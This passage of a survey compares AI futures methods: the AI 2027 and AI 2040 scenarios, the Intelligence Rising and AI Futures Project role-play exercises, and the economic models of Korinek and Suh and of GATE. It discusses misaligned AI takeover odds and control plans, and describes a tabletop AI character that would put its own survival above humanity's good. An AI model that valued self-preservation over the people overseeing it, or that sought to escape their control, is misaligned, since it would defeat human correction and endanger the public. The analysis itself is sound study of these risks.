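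The projects also share numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, predicts that the world's AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5, so that company's computing power will grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The Centre usually treated this forecast as an upper bound for its own estimates, though its starting factor for Take-off is slightly higher. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, another scenario project, also draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work but assumes that growth will slow.

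This kind of dependence makes agreement between teams weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a fast takeoff is as likely as not, and that a careful team is three times as likely to predict one if it is coming as if it isn't. One team's prediction raises the reader's probability to 75 per cent, and a second, independent prediction raises it to 90. If the second team adopted the first team's view, the probability should stay at 75. Real projects fall somewhere in between, because reviewers influence a team's conclusions without determining them.

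The Centre's team considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios and decided against it. Take-off is in the set, like Plateau, as something that could happen, so the set shouldn't count as a second prediction alongside *AI 2027*. The resemblance between Take-off and *AI 2027* mainly shows that people who talk to each other find similar events plausible and worth preparing for.

The differences are a little more informative. The Centre heard from two *AI 2027* authors and still included a stall in AI progress and an international licensing treaty, both of which *AI 2027* leaves out. This suggests that the team did not find the case for a rapid takeoff strong enough to ignore other futures. It is weak evidence, because a team that wants variety can include a future without believing in it. Comparing the two projects would also not reveal an error they share. If the computing forecast from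 *AI 2027* is too high, for example, the Centre's upper bound is too high as well.

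## Intelligence Rising: futures produced by role-play

The Centre for Future Generations did not consider a long standoff between the United States and China until outside reviewers suggested it. A tabletop exercise brings out such possibilities earlier because people act for governments, companies or AI systems and respond to each other, while a facilitator decides what follows. Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University, applies this method to a race for advanced AI. The storyline isn't written in advance, but the designers' rules determine much of it.

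### How a game produces a future

The first version, played in 2017, had almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In these early games, players chose roles such as president, technology executive or campaigner, and could attempt anything they had time to think of. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiated and took private and public actions, and the facilitator then told them how the world had changed.

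In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and most people content because of a universal basic income. Somebody had reportedly built AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. The facilitator decided what the players' actions led to, so the unemployment figure is not the output of an economic model.

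Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. A game with 40 actions would then include four unlikely ones. If they are independent, the chance that all four would happen is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A finished game is therefore very different from *AI 2027*, which was written by looking for the most plausible next step each time.

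The designers added more structure at a workshop in 2019. Two of the four teams now play states and two play technology companies. A "technology tree" sets out which discoveries must come before others, and each team divides a limited supply of AI "talent" between research and products. Teams also have a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), and may take only two policy actions per turn. A "world chaos" score tracks global instability. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists five versions for different audiences, including an online game and an educational board game.

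### One round, move by move

The 2019 game had eight players: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet, which owns Google. In a hypothetical round, the two presidents agree during negotiations to restrict AI hacking tools. Each team then commits to its moves without seeing anybody else's.

| Team | Policy actions | Research |
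|---|---|---|
| United States | Sign the agreement; secretly break into Tencent's network to check that it complies | None this turn |
| China | Sign the agreement; offer Alphabet's researchers money to move to China | None this turn |
| Alphabet | Lobby Washington to exempt existing products; raise its researchers' pay | Five units of talent on a hacking tool, in private |
| Tencent | Strengthen its network security; propose joint safety research to Alphabet | Three units of talent on a similar tool, in private |

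The facilitator resolves all of this at once. She compares American cyber power with Tencent's defences and rules that the Americans get in but leave traces. Research results depend on dice rolls, with one die for each unit of talent. If a project succeeds when at least one die shows a six, Alphabet has a 60 per cent chance of success and Tencent 42 per cent. With the same plans, Tencent, the smaller project, would therefore succeed while Alphabet failed in about one game in six (17 per cent).

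The facilitator then announces that the agreement is in force and that Tencent has found American spies in its network. China's president has to decide next turn whether to keep an agreement with a government that broke into a Chinese company an hour after signing it. The Americans only wanted to check compliance, but they may have destroyed the agreement. A lone author could invent this sequence but would know both sides' secrets while writing it, whereas the players have to act without knowing the other side's.

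A debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals what was hidden, and the players judge how well their roles achieved their goals, what surprised them and which rulings they disagree with. In the early games, the debrief was the main check on the facilitator, because experts could object to rulings they thought absurd and explain why.

### What recurred in 43 games

The fullest analysis of the game, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. An expert in structured interviewing questioned the game's three senior facilitators to draw out its lessons.

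The findings are therefore mostly what three people remembered and judged important. Only 17 of the 43 games have written records. People remember a game that ended in a nuclear crisis more easily than one spent on export rules, so the dramatic patterns may have been less common than they seemed. The games before 2022 also took place online, and the designers told Axios that they learn more from playing in person (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025).

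In the facilitators' experience, races between the teams were destabilising, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Companies and their governments wanted different things. Cybersecurity was critical, and an unexpected crisis could change a game's course.

In almost all the games described in the 2019 paper, players raced for more advanced technology, putting as much as they could into research. They kept going even when they couldn't say what the next advance was worth, or when earlier ones had proved risky. People in power might behave the same way, but the racing could also be a product of the game. Someone who has set aside an afternoon to play, and can see the most advanced technologies at the end of the technology tree, will probably want to reach them. A real chief executive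 has some of the same curiosity, but she also has to answer to shareholders and could go to prison if she breaks the law.

The conditions for cooperation are more useful, because they differ from game to game while the rules stay the same. Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they were inclined to be public-spirited, when cooperation began early and kept growing, or when everyone recognised a common threat, which could be a major accident or a dangerous technology close to completion. Players sometimes forgave earlier spying and sabotage once they saw the threat. Cooperation on safety, with some limits on destabilising uses of AI, was often necessary for all players to do well.

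Players also formed alliances across teams. Governments sided with companies or with each other, and sometimes the heads of rival AI laboratories formed a stable coalition of their own. *AI 2027* has no such coalition of laboratory heads, and an author who thinks of each company as a single actor would probably not consider one.

As AI opened up more lines of research, players couldn't compare them all. Some chose at random or took the first acceptable option, while others fixed on one distant technology and ignored everything else. Avin and colleagues admit that the game's design partly caused this, but they suspect that real decision-makers would have the same difficulty if AI sped up research.

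### The default in the rules

In Intelligence Rising, the companies race ahead unless governments act. This resembles the Government Office for Science's default, in which policy stays the same, except that the players can change policy during the game. Progress in the game is also faster than Gruetzemacher and colleagues' median estimate.

The limit of two policy actions probably strengthens the default. Research has its own allocation every turn, so a team can race without giving up anything else. A team that wants to negotiate a treaty, inspect a laboratory and regulate a product has to choose among them. This is partly realistic, since presidents have little time and companies do research every day. But it means some racing would remain even if no player cared about winning.

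In 2019, Avin and colleagues defended the fast pace by arguing that role-play works best for large and uncertain changes, that a dramatic game holds people's attention, and that leaders most need practice if the changes come soon. They tell players in every debrief that the fast pace is an assumption. Their more practical reason for it was that they couldn't stage a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. A player can imagine being the next American president but has no idea what a president will want in 2060. The method therefore favours short timelines, regardless of what its users believe about AI.

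Intelligence Rising is also poorly suited to other kinds of slow futures. In the 2019 version, each AI product has a card that lists the technology it requires and its effect on the game's scores. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of reorganisation between a product and its effect, which would be dull to play through in a five-hour game. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear is even harder to play, because people make every government's and company's decisions until the end of the game.

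Avin and colleagues also acknowledge that their game takes the view of powerful people and leaves out marginalised groups. Those groups could affect the race. In the invented round above, Alphabet's engineers might refuse to build a hacking tool, but nobody plays them.

### An exercise with a seat for the AI

The AI Futures Project runs exercises that start much later in the transition to advanced AI. When play begins, an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The project drew on its exercises for *AI 2027* and later used them to test the plan in *AI 2040*.

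One participant plays the AI. Steven Adler recalls playing it in a group of about a dozen in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to.

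The design of the exercise limits how far its results can count as evidence. Most runs end in superintelligence, but the exercise takes its pace from a forecast in which superintelligence arrives within the year, so it arrives unless the players stop it. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every run, but the story opens just after a major theft. Dice decide whether the AI begins with dangerous values, so a high share of bad endings could simply reflect the odds the designers chose. The same applies to Intelligence Rising, where dice also help decide the endings. The players contribute how people respond in these situations, for example whether they notice the danger and whom they tell.

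Adler also points out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his. That makes the exercise too easy for the humans. But the facilitator can make it too hard by ruling that the AI's attempts at persuasion succeed because it is meant to be so capable. Nobody knows how persuasive such a system would be, so the ruling rests on the facilitator's opinion.

### Does role-play predict what people do?

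There is some evidence that role-play can help predict decisions in conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people predicted very badly when asked to imagine themselves in somebody else's position, and experts did no better than novices. When people took the roles and interacted with each other, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. Thinking through how several parties with different goals will respond to each other seems to be too hard for one person, however knowledgeable.

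This supports using role-play to predict a single decision, such as how China responds to an American break-in. It supports predicting a whole game much less, because role-players who were right about each decision 70 per cent of the time would get six in a row right only 12 per cent of the time. In an AI game, the later decisions also depend on technology that nobody has built.

The players must also understand their roles. Most have some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but Avin and colleagues found that fewer knew this about the head of an AI laboratory. A facilitator can brief them, but their decisions will then roughly follow the facilitator's view of how laboratories behave. Avin had warned in his survey of methods that role-play depends strongly on the available expertise and the facilitator's skill, and that gaps in a group's knowledge can derail it. The AI Futures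 Project's guests from AI companies help with this problem, though people who agree to simulate an AI catastrophe may be more worried about one than their colleagues are.

Roles also change how people read evidence. In experiments that Avin and colleagues cite, people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. This is useful if real officials have the same bias, because the game will reproduce it. But it is a problem in the debrief, when a player who has spent the afternoon defending China's interests has to say how likely the outcome was.

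Intelligence Rising also aims to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A game can do this well without being accurate. Players who leave more worried than they arrived have learned what an AI crisis might feel like, but the designers had already decided that the game would include one.

### Repeated runs and artificial players

Running the same scenario many times can help separate the players' influence on the outcome from that of the rules. RAND does this on a small scale in its Day After AGI exercises. Participants play senior members of the US National Security Council who meet during an AI crisis to recommend a response to the President. One of RAND's reports covers four runs of a single scenario.

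Keeping the scenario fixed makes it easier to compare how different groups respond to it. But with only four runs, a response that groups choose half the time would still appear in every run one time in 16. The format is also limited because everyone at the table belongs to the same government, so other countries' reactions have to come from the script. Research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong suggests that interaction between opposing sides makes role-play accurate.

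Language models could in principle play the same game thousands of times, with one rule changed in each batch. If the teams still raced when treaties no longer used up a policy action, the limit on actions would not explain the racing. But someone would first have to show that the models act as people or states would. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes one such test, a wargame about an invented Arctic crisis in November 2025. The players were defence attachés from NATO countries, and the game tested whether an AI adversary could credibly simulate a state. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related project by the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel as a study of how people and conversational AI can work together.

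Credibility is easier to achieve than accuracy. An attaché can find a simulated Russia convincing because it does what attachés expect, even though the real Russia might act differently. A better test would give human teams and models the same past crisis, unfamiliar to both, and compare their decisions with what the governments did. This is difficult because the models have been trained on accounts of most of recorded history. Their training data probably also includes a good deal about AI races, so a model that chooses to race when playing an AI company may only be repeating a story from that data.

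## An economic model of the transition: Korinek and Suh

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) make a few assumptions about technology and human work, then use equations to calculate what happens to output and wages, rather than relying on judgement as the facilitator of Intelligence Rising does. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can perform, which is stricter than most definitions.

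### Work as a list of tasks

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to perform the task. By this measure, walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, is far more complex than adding up a spreadsheet. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This level, the frontier of automation, rises exponentially at a fixed rate, much as computing power has done.

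In the model, the list of tasks never changes. Many economists would object that technology creates new tasks for people, as it always has. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old tasks. "Prompt engineering", or writing instructions for an AI system, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If they are right, a machine that can do all the small tasks can also do any job people invent later.

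Output *Y* depends on the share of tasks that machines can do (*f*), the amount of capital such as computers and robots (*K*), the amount of labour (*L*) and the general level of productivity (*A*):

*Y* = *A* × [*f*^(1/σ) × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*f*)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh generally set it below 1, so a shortage of one task holds back all the others. In their simulations σ is 0.5, and the formula becomes much simpler:

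*Y* = *A* / (*f*²/*K* + (1−*f*)²/*L*)

Workers earn what one more unit of labour would add to output:

wage = (*Y*²/*A*) × ((1−*f*)/*L*)²

These formulas apply while labour is scarce, that is, while *K*/*L* is greater than *f*/(1−*f*). Once labour is no longer scarce, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and the wage equals the return on a machine, *A*. Output is then *A* × (*K* + *L*). Everybody still has a job, so automation in this model can harm workers only by lowering their pay.

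### A small example

Suppose *A* and *L* are both 1. The table shows what happens as machines take over more tasks, first with 4 units of capital and then with 9.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 9 | 9 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines do the simple tasks cheaply and people can concentrate on the rest. With 4 units of capital, the wage peaks when machines can do a little over half of the tasks. After that, workers compete for too few remaining tasks, and when machines can do 80 per cent of them all, the wage is back where it started, although output has grown fivefold.

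More capital can prevent this fall. If people save enough to raise capital from 4 units to 9 while automation goes from 60 to 80 per cent, the wage rises to 3.24. But the capital required grows very quickly. At 99 per cent automation, it takes more than 99 units to keep the wage above 1, and at 100 per cent no amount is enough, because people are no longer needed for any task.

### The race between automation and capital

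Whether wages eventually collapse therefore depends first on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, the frontier will eventually pass it, and wages will collapse no matter how much people save. If they don't, some work will always be left for people, and whether wages collapse will depend on whether capital grows fast enough.

Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) sets out the case for each view. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have moved on to more complex work as machines took over simpler tasks, which suggests that there is no limit to how complex human work can become. On the other hand, the brain is a physical object that processes a finite amount of information, so there should be a limit. The argument from the brain seems stronger to the extent that the historical record fits both views, since wages also rise at first in a world with a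 limit and fall only when machines get close to it. But we can't infer from a limit in the brain when machines will reach it, or whether they will do the hardest tasks at a reasonable price.

If there is no limit, what happens to wages in the long run depends on the speed of automation. Once machines do nearly everything, capital grows by (*A* − ρ − δ)/η a year. Korinek and Suh set *A* at 0.5, people's impatience to consume (ρ) at 0.04, the yearly wear on machines (δ) at 0.1, and people's preference for steady consumption (η) at 2. Capital then grows by (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18 per cent a year. Putting these values into their formulas for wages gives the following long-run results.

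| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1% | Grow by 2% a year |
| 9% | Grow by 18% a year |
| 15% | Grow by 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Fall to *A* and stay there |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9 per cent a year, because there is plenty of capital to put to use. Above that rate, capital becomes the constraint, and above 18 per cent it cannot keep up with automation. Someone who accepts these numbers and believes that human work has no limit should want automation to go much faster than the 1 per cent a year in the most conservative scenario. If human work does have a limit, the gain in wages would be only temporary.

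### Four scenarios

Every scenario has the same steadily rising frontier. The scenarios differ mainly in how complex human tasks are, as Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1% a year and never reach zero | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Reach zero after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
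| Aggressive AGI | Reach zero after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fall quickly, then slowly, and never reach zero | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 per cent a year in the business-as-usual scenario, and eventually by 18 per cent a year in both AGI scenarios. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a wage of about 1.40. In the AGI scenarios it falls to 0.5, so workers lose almost two thirds of their pay.

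In the bout of automation scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks, perhaps most office work, but law or custom reserves others for people. Wages collapse because the economy doesn't yet have enough capital. Around year 9 it has enough, labour becomes scarce again, and wages start to grow. A government that saw wages collapse in year 3 could not tell from that alone whether it was in this scenario or in aggressive AGI, though workers would need temporary help in the first and a permanent replacement for wages in the second.

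The dates are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The 18 per cent growth rate also assumes that *A* is 0.5, and the same formula gives 8 per cent if *A* is 0.3. The direction of each path is more reliable than its numbers, because wages collapse under full automation whatever values one chooses.

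Unlike the UK government, Korinek and Suh change one assumption at a time, so anyone who disagrees with a result can find the assumption that produced it.

### Two scenarios with the name of a default

In the "business as usual" scenario, the frontier of automation rises exponentially forever, but the future looks ordinary because human work has no maximum complexity and each step of technical progress automates only a small part of what is left. Korinek adds that displaced workers move into jobs that are on average more productive than their old ones. The result is a trend default, which continues the growth that rich countries have had for a century, largely because Korinek and Suh assume that automation continues at a familiar pace.

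Korinek and Suh call AGI in 20 years the "baseline", so readers could mistake either scenario for what they expect, but neither is. Korinek wrote in December 2023 that he was highly uncertain but gave business as usual and the two AGI scenarios more than 10 per cent each, which means any one of them could have a probability of up to 80 per cent. He recommends that governments treat the three like an investor's portfolio and test their tax systems and welfare programmes against each, because preparing for only one would be reckless when leading experts disagree so much.

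The business-as-usual scenario is also fragile. Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, and that accounts for a tenth of production. With everything else unchanged, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. The fixed resource makes each additional machine less useful, so people stop accumulating machines and automation outpaces capital accumulation. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expects that such resources may also become more expensive relative to labour, which would hurt workers who need housing and food.

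This result is surprising because land was just as fixed over the last two centuries, yet wages rose. The most likely reason is that productivity also rose, while this version of the model holds it constant. In another version, AI also automates research, so productivity (*A*) keeps growing. If discoveries get neither easier nor harder as knowledge accumulates, and machines do half of all research tasks, growth becomes explosive once machines also do more than half of ordinary production. If discoveries get harder at a certain rate (θ = −1 in the paper's notation), the threshold rises to three quarters. Wages then rise with productivity even after labour is no longer scarce.

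Taken literally, that version implies that output becomes infinite shortly after year 10. Korinek and Suh accept that fixed resources would eventually stop this, but they do not combine the two versions. Their model therefore does not show what workers would earn in the future that *AI 2027* describes, in which AI automates research but still needs land, metals and energy.

### When investment sets the pace

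In Korinek and Suh's model, the frontier rises at the same speed however much people spend on AI. In *GATE* (2025), a model by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues that Epoch AI released in March 2025, the speed depends on spending. Investment goes to chips and to research on hardware and algorithms. The added computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment.

In GATE, automation begins to rise at one level of computing power and is complete at another. If the second level is 10,000 times the first, each tenfold increase between them automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. Users can change both levels, but by default every task eventually becomes automatable, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

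In the model that Epoch AI announced in *GATE* (2025), growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year, and it speeds up long before automation is complete. With the standard settings described in Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Those settings also produce growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI does not present the results as its own forecasts.

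To make the model less extreme, its designers added three obstacles. Investors are unsure how far automation can go, companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers whose tasks disappear cannot move to other tasks. Even with all three, when 40 per cent of tasks are automated, the economy grows 12 per cent a year, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the 20th century.

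GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit that the model may be missing something investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely. Accounting for uncertainty and for benefits that investors don't capture lowers the model's initial investment only from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

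GATE doesn't calculate wages, so it cannot replace Korinek and Suh's model. Erdil and colleagues let a single benevolent planner make every investment decision, and there are no market prices. They also leave out AI's effect on research in other fields, such as medicine or materials, which could make growth even faster. In their model, AI cannot improve its own software so fast that capabilities take off ahead of the economy, as happens in *AI 2027*.

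### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less growth from AI. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his corresponding estimate for GDP, an increase of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the whole decade. At 18 per cent annual growth, output would increase more than fivefold in the same time.

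Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on each, a method based on Hulten's theorem. In an invented example, if AI makes tasks that account for 5 per cent of the economy 13 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.65 per cent. He takes his actual figures from existing studies of which tasks AI can help with and how much time or money it saves.

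Both inputs are much larger in Korinek and Suh's model. At their starting values, machines can do 61 per cent of tasks, and using a machine costs about 0.16, compared with 1.40 for a worker. Automating another 2 per cent of all tasks would raise output by about 4 per cent, several times Acemoglu's limit for a decade. The AGI scenarios then automate the remaining 37 per cent.

So the disagreement is mainly about what AI will be able to do within ten years and how cheaply, and only a little about economics. Acemoglu based his figure on what early AI tools could do, and it will be too low if AI soon handles many more tasks at a fraction of the cost. Potlogea and Ho find confident scepticism hard to justify, because a standard economic model usually produced much faster growth even after they added the sceptics' obstacles. But they also assumed that enough computing power would make it possible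 to automate tasks, which sceptics doubt. They also acknowledge that critics fault GATE for ignoring the robots that physical work would require and slow diffusion, which is the main obstacle in Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

### A future without enemies

Neither model contains misaligned AI, a war or a contested election. Korinek and Suh mention existential risk only when they review other people's work. In their main model, more automation never reduces output, so the worst outcome their scenarios could show was wages falling while other people got rich. They could not have shown AI making society as a whole poorer.

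This turns the transition into a distribution problem that looks easy to solve. Korinek points out that cheap machines cause both the rapid growth and the fall in wages, so it should be possible to compensate workers. In the earlier example, when automation goes from 80 to 100 per cent with 9 units of capital, workers lose 2.24 and owners of capital gain 3.24, so the owners could repay workers in full and still keep 1. The main model doesn't require this transfer, because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. Real workers who own little would need a government that taxes the owners, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state would keep doing so once it no longer depended on people's work.

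The omissions also affect what the models imply about speed. Korinek and Suh consider a government that slows automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, it starts holding automation back around year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. The model includes no foreign rival that might overtake the country, and the delay provides no extra time to make AI safe. GATE's planner likewise spends $25 trillion in a model that leaves out the risk of an AI catastrophe. Potlogea and Ho concede that one would have to weigh AI's harms to others against the case for investing more, but GATE does not quantify those harms.

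## AI 2040: a scenario written to test a plan

Korinek and Suh's slowdown leaves out foreign rivals and the dangers of AI. Both are central to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, in which a 2029 agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A. Four of the six authors also worked on *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the other two, argued in the debate over gradual disempowerment that people with honest AI advisers would not give up their power.

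### A recommendation with predictions attached

The AI Futures Project predicts what Plan A would do if adopted, but not that it will be adopted. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, that five of the scenario's authors put the chance of adoption at between 3 and 15 per cent. Separating the plan's effects from its adoption lets the group work out a policy it considers good but unlikely, and lets critics examine each question separately. For example, someone who thinks China would never sign can still ask whether the inspections would work if it did.

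However, a prediction that begins "if governments adopt the plan" is easy to misread as an estimate of how well the plan would work for any government. Governments willing to sign such an agreement are probably more cautious than most, and their caution would help in other ways too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan would work 80 per cent of the time under cautious governments and 20 per cent of the time under others. If only cautious governments sign, a forecaster can truthfully say that the plan works in 80 per cent of the cases where governments adopt it. But if an adviser persuaded a less cautious government to sign, the plan would still have only a 20 per cent chance of working.

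Governments also have to keep the agreement after they sign it, through American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Part of what the group presents as prediction therefore depends on governments repeatedly making the recommended choice. If the agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 per cent chance (0.95¹¹) of surviving the 11 years to 2040. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of the scenario, considers a collapse the biggest risk, according to Hamamoto. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

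### How Plan A works

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the president proposes to end the AI race. China accepts because it fears unemployment, rogue AI and what America might do with a superintelligence. Neither country trusts the other, so they start with crude measures that are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops. Companies may keep running their existing models, but both countries install devices in each other's data centres to detect any training. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined.

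Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Regulators slow progress whenever they are not confident that it is safe.
- Companies publish almost all of their AI research, so that rivals and auditors can look for hidden goals.
- Dozens of companies in many countries use the published methods to catch up with the leaders.
- Regulators steer companies towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because officials can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

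AI matches the best human experts in every field in 2035. Regulators then hold it at that level for about five years while researchers work on alignment, before allowing a careful move to superintelligence in 2040.

The scenario also includes a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where the other's forces could easily reach them, so China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the agreement breaks down, the United States would try to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy them first. A country that cheats would therefore lose its own computing power, but no one would have to be killed.

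### Four alternatives and the default behind them

The group compares Plan A with four other courses of action, one of which (Plan C) has a stricter variant. The table follows Hamamoto's account. Eli Lifland estimated the length of takeoff (here, the time from automated coding to an AI that could seize power) and the chances of two outcomes if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' views on whether each plan will happen.

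| Plan | What the United States does | Takeoff | No misaligned takeover | Great future | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
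| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt to frontier development | – | – | – | – |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D.

In Plan B, the president merges the American laboratories into one project, and the conflict with China grows from hacking to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and risking war. In Plan C, the leading company pauses reluctantly, then starts again when competitors catch up. In Plan D, companies spend as little as 1 per cent of their resources on safety. AI makes their software research five times faster in early 2030 and 10,000 times faster a year later.

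The group sympathises with Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. It still prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade, after which the race would resume with less alignment research done. A halt also helps cheats, because a small secret project can eventually overtake developers who have stopped, whereas under Plan A it would have to catch up with developers who are still advancing.

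All these plans respond to the default that AI 2040 argues for, in which people lose control of superintelligent AI if the race continues. If companies do align it, a tiny group, perhaps one person, would command the only superintelligences in the world. Every author who gave estimates considers Plan D, in which the race continues, the most likely course. The estimates are less bleak than the group's summary of "extinction or irreversible concentration of power", since Lifland gives Plan D a 25 per cent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and a 10 per cent chance of a great future.

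Multiplying the last two columns shows that Plan A contributes between 1 and 6 percentage points to the chance of a great future, and Plan D between 2.5 and 5. A great future is about as likely to come from Plan D, the race, as from Plan A, because Plan D is so much more likely to happen. This suggests that making Plan D slightly safer could be worth as much as making Plan A slightly more likely, though it is not an argument for racing.

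The authors also disagree about how much Plan A would help. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the risk of a misaligned takeover in the Plan C storyline at about 20 per cent, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70. No author puts the risk under Plan A below 19 per cent. The figures may not assume exactly the same conditions, but taken at face value they imply that Greenblatt prefers Plan A mostly for reasons other than takeover risk, such as spreading power more widely.

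### Scenario scrutiny

The group wrote a story because it thinks most policies for advanced AI show serious flaws when somebody tries to describe how they would succeed. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test in which whoever proposes a policy writes a detailed, plausible account of how it makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. At each step, the writer checks whether every actor is doing what best serves its own interests. If a government or company could gain by behaving differently, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

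One of the group's examples, retraining displaced workers, shows how writing a scenario can expose an unstated assumption. Retraining seems sensible for AI because it helped after earlier waves of automation. But in a story where AI does all office work, people retrain for manual jobs, and automated researchers then start to solve robotics, so the author has to say how long the manual jobs last. The policy might still work if robots take 30 years, but it depends on that timing.

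The test also led the authors to revise *AI 2040*. They wanted the two countries to pause before either had built a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and made this research one of their own priorities.

The group regards the test as a minimum standard. It compares a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which is not enough to earn the contract. A reader objected that the check on interests is unreliable with a leader like Donald Trump, who often acts on impulse. This weakens the test, since such a president might sign an agreement that no adviser thought possible, then abandon it a month later.

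### Would America admit Chinese inspectors?

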